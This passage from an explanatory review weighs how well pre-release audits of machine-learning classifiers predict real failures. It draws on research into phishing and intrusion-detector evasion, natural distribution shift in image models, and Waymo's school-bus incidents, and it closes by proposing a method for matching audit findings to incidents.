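Three of the four laboratory changes therefore fooled the detector without making people more suspicious. People often overlooked even large changes. The researchers analysed 89 comments on pages with a new background, and only 3 mentioned the background.

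The real evasive pages fooled fewer people than the ordinary ones, but the tricks may not be the reason. The two sets came from different years and partly from different brands, so the evasive pages may have been less well made. Yuan and colleagues also told participants that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more careful than they would be at home, but the screenshots left out the web address, which can reveal that a page is fake.

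Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 participants real phishing pages that had evaded detection, without mentioning phishing. Some pages fooled almost everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others. An auditor who counts every missed page equally would give a crude imitation the same weight as a page that could cause serious financial loss.

### What evasion costs

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose whichever working method takes the least money and effort, and that researchers measure both badly. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing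 instead of an algorithm.

In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact minimum effort needed to evade a phishing classifier. They used a public collection of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Improving a surface feature by one level, such as from suspicious to neutral, counts as one unit of effort, roughly a change that a phisher can make within a day. Improving a feature such as the age of the domain counts as four units, because it takes weeks. The search tries combinations of changes in order of total effort, starting with the lowest, until the classifier accepts the page.

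The median effort needed to evade the classifier was 2 units for all four types, even though each had looked excellent on ordinary test data. More than 80% of the changes involved three features that are easy to change. With the full set of features, about 31% of the pages needed only one change of one unit.

The researchers conclude that the choice of features matters more than the choice of classifier, but their proof shows only that if half of the detected pages can evade a classifier through a single lowest-cost change, the median evasion cost can't exceed the cost of that change. A different classifier might let fewer pages evade it this way. Their evidence that classifiers hardly differ comes from testing four of them on a benchmark, with costs the researchers assigned. They also changed lists of features and never built the corresponding web pages.

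Boulila, Dacier and colleagues found in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* that phishers often prepare in advance. In the attacks they studied, the median delay between registering a domain and sending the phishing message was about 24 days. This casts doubt on a version of the test that treats some slow changes as impossible, on the grounds that phishing campaigns are too short for a domain to build up a good record. A phisher can register many domains at once and let them age, so waiting may be much easier than the model assumes.

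### Attacks that keep the page away from the classifier

Boulila and colleagues studied emails that had passed the commercial filters of five companies between January and October 2024. Employees reported the messages, and experts confirmed 5,181 as malicious. Of these, 1,551 led to working pages with fake login forms, nearly three-quarters of which imitated the companies' own login pages.

Many of the attackers' techniques kept the filter from reaching the malicious page. Some sites detected automated scanners and showed them harmless content. Some messages put the address in a QR code, which the victim would open on a phone outside the company's defences. Phishers also exploited a bug that stopped filters from extracting the address from a QR code.

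Even a perfect classifier would miss a phishing page that never reaches it, and an audit that feeds altered pages directly to the classifier would not detect this kind of failure. To find it, an auditor has to send complete messages through the installed product. The sample includes only messages that an employee found suspicious, so it can't show how common each technique is among all successful attacks.

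Other products also have several layers of defence. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having four layers. The early ones, they say, block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn from repeated queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. An auditor who tests only that layer may find errors that an outsider would struggle to exploit.

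### Intrusion detection

The case against gradient attacks is strongest for network intrusion detection, where a classifier scans a company's network traffic for signs of an attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023; draft revised March 2026) lists what an attacker would need and examines whether an outsider could get it.

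The classifier receives a list of features, such as packet sizes and the time between packets. An outsider usually doesn't know which features are on the list. As with the malicious apps discussed earlier, the outsider also has to change the traffic itself without breaking the attack. Many features are hard to change independently. For example, nobody can make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between all its packets. Other features depend on how the victim's computer replies.

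Querying is also difficult, because only the company's own staff see the alerts. Some researchers assume the attacker has already broken in and can read them. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker could try changes one by one and wouldn't need gradients. They also report experiments in which regularly retraining the classifier on recent traffic made gradient attacks less effective, even without adversarial examples in the training data.

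The paper's title claims more than its argument supports. The paper identifies three routes that might work: making blind changes to the traffic, inferring the detector's decisions from indirect signs, and training a surrogate model on up-to-date information about the detector's training data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but calls simple blind changes the most practical attack. An auditor of an intrusion detector should therefore prioritize changes like padding packets or slowing down an attack, and treat a failure found by editing the feature list as unconfirmed until someone reproduces it with real traffic.

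### What the record may miss

The lack of recorded gradient attacks is weak evidence that nobody uses them. A successful evasion looks like normal traffic or a harmless page, so the victim may never report it. Even when investigators find the page, they can't tell from a blurred logo whether a person or an algorithm chose the blur. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

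Investigators can estimate how many evasions they are missing if they have two independent ways of finding them. Suppose users report 60 evasive pages in a month, and a separate team of analysts finds 40, including 20 that users also reported. Users caught half of the analysts' pages, so they probably caught about half of all evasive pages, which would put the total at about 120. If the pages that fool users also tend to fool analysts, the true number is higher.

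An attacker may find the same inputs without computing gradients as with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could follow the same procedure as a gradient search, but make random changes and keep the best. An auditor's gradient search could then reveal in minutes what an attacker might find in weeks of trial and error. This is true only if the attacker can make the same kinds of changes as the auditor and can tell which ones helped.

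AI tools may also change which attacks are cheap. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part for criminals is engineering many varied attacks without an obvious common signature, not optimising an adversarial example. AI agents can now do much of that engineering. They can read a defence's code and write attacks tailored to it, as the earlier section on search strength described, so a record of phishing from 2022 may be a poor guide to what criminals do now.

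There is less direct evidence that criminals have made this change. *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email*, a blog post by the security training company KnowBe4, describes a fake Google Cloud page with code for detecting automated scanners. KnowBe4's analysts attribute the code to a language model because it contains long explanatory comments. Even if they are right, the model helped with a familiar method of hiding a page from scanners and did not craft an adversarial example.

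### Ordinary photographs and natural shifts

In ordinary use, a classifier fails without anyone trying to cause an error, because the inputs differ from its training data. Perhaps a camera is new, or people photograph objects from unusual angles. Researchers call this difference a natural distribution shift. Even a small shift can lower accuracy. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and the accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

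In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues examined whether classifiers that withstand artificial changes also cope better with natural ones. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The artificial changes included noise, simulated weather and adversarial examples.

A simple comparison of accuracy would be misleading, because a better classifier tends to do better on every test. The researchers therefore compared each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

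effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted photographs − accuracy expected of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy

Suppose standard models that are 75% accurate on ordinary photographs are typically 63% accurate on the new ones. A specially trained model that is also 75% accurate on ordinary photographs but 68% accurate on the new ones has an effective robustness of 5 points. If it is 63% accurate on the new ones, the special training hasn't helped with this shift, however well the model resists noise.

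Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Most techniques for making models robust gave no benefit on the natural shifts in the study. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the drop in accuracy.

An auditor therefore shouldn't use robust accuracy at 4/255 to predict how well a classifier will perform with a new camera. But the study compared scores for whole models, not individual errors, so it doesn't rule out that a particular failure found by an auditor, such as misreading signs in low sun, will occur in use.

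Current vision models learn from far more varied data, often hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, an early model of this kind, closed up to 75% of the accuracy gap between ordinary and shifted photographs. To test how much of this improvement is real generalisation, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings and other artistic images from the training data of CLIP models. In a 2025 paper, they reported that much of the models' success on such images had depended on seeing similar ones in training.

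The 2025 paper introducing the LAION-C test set argued that blur and compression are so common on the web that older tests of these distortions no longer present large models with anything new. LAION-C uses six unusual distortions instead, and the best models matched or beat the best human participants on them. That is a large improvement on the models of 2020, but these distortions are still artificial. An auditor who wants to know how a model handles images from a new camera should test it on photographs taken with that camera.

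### Robotaxis and school buses

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. After media coverage of a video of the incident, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. The district said five of these happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles.

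These failures were discovered partly because Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Most errors by driverless cars have no such independent record, so a list of known incidents will overrepresent the kinds that someone happens to record.

As in the earlier track tests, the cause may have been planning rather than perception. If so, testing the classifier on photographs of stop arms would have found nothing wrong.

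The recall file doesn't show whether Waymo had tested its cars with a stopped school bus. US rules require a manufacturer that reports a safety defect to describe it and list the main events that led to its discovery, but not to list the tests the product passed before release. Waymo may therefore have run such a test even if the file doesn't mention one. The car might have passed it, or failed it in a way that engineers thought they had fixed.

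### What a proper comparison would need

Researchers would need to record audit findings before release and match them with later incidents to learn how well audits predict failures. No published study appears to have done this for a deployed classifier. The phishing studies start with failures in use and have no earlier audit to compare them with. The track experiments compared simulated and real failures, but the researchers chose the real situations themselves.

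Suppose an auditor registers 40 types of failure, and the developer repairs 15 before release. Over the next year, investigators find 30 types of failure in use (all these figures are invented):

| | Seen in use | Not seen in use |
|---|---|---|
| Registered and not repaired | 12 | 13 |
| Not registered | 18 | Unknown |

Twelve of the 25 unrepaired findings occurred in use (48%), and the audit had predicted 12 of the 30 types of failure seen in use (40%). The 15 repaired findings have to be left out of this calculation. If none of them occurs, the repairs may have worked, and counting them as false alarms could understate how many of the audit's findings were real. Researchers could check whether these failures would have occurred without the repairs by running later inputs from real use through the unrepaired version.

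The 13 findings not seen in use aren't necessarily false alarms either. Some of the failures might occur only in rare situations, and others might have gone unnoticed. To find out, the developer would need to collect complaints, save a random sample of inputs, and have people check the classifier's answers on that sample. It would also need to record how often each situation arose, because ten thousand encounters with school buses without a failure are much better evidence of a false alarm than ten.

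The auditor must also describe each finding precisely in advance. "Fails in bad weather" would match almost any winter accident, while "misreads this sign with this sticker" might never match anything. The people doing the matching should follow a rule fixed before release and shouldn't know which failures the audit predicted. Failures caused by attackers need a separate table from ordinary ones, since an attacker may read a published finding and cause the failure it describes.

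Developers have most of the data needed for this comparison but little reason to publish a list of known weaknesses. An auditor could instead deposit the findings with a regulator or another trusted party, which would keep them secret until the comparison. For the carmaker's sign classifier, the auditor would deposit the sticker results and the list of misread photographs before the first car is sold, and these would later be compared with signs misread on the road.
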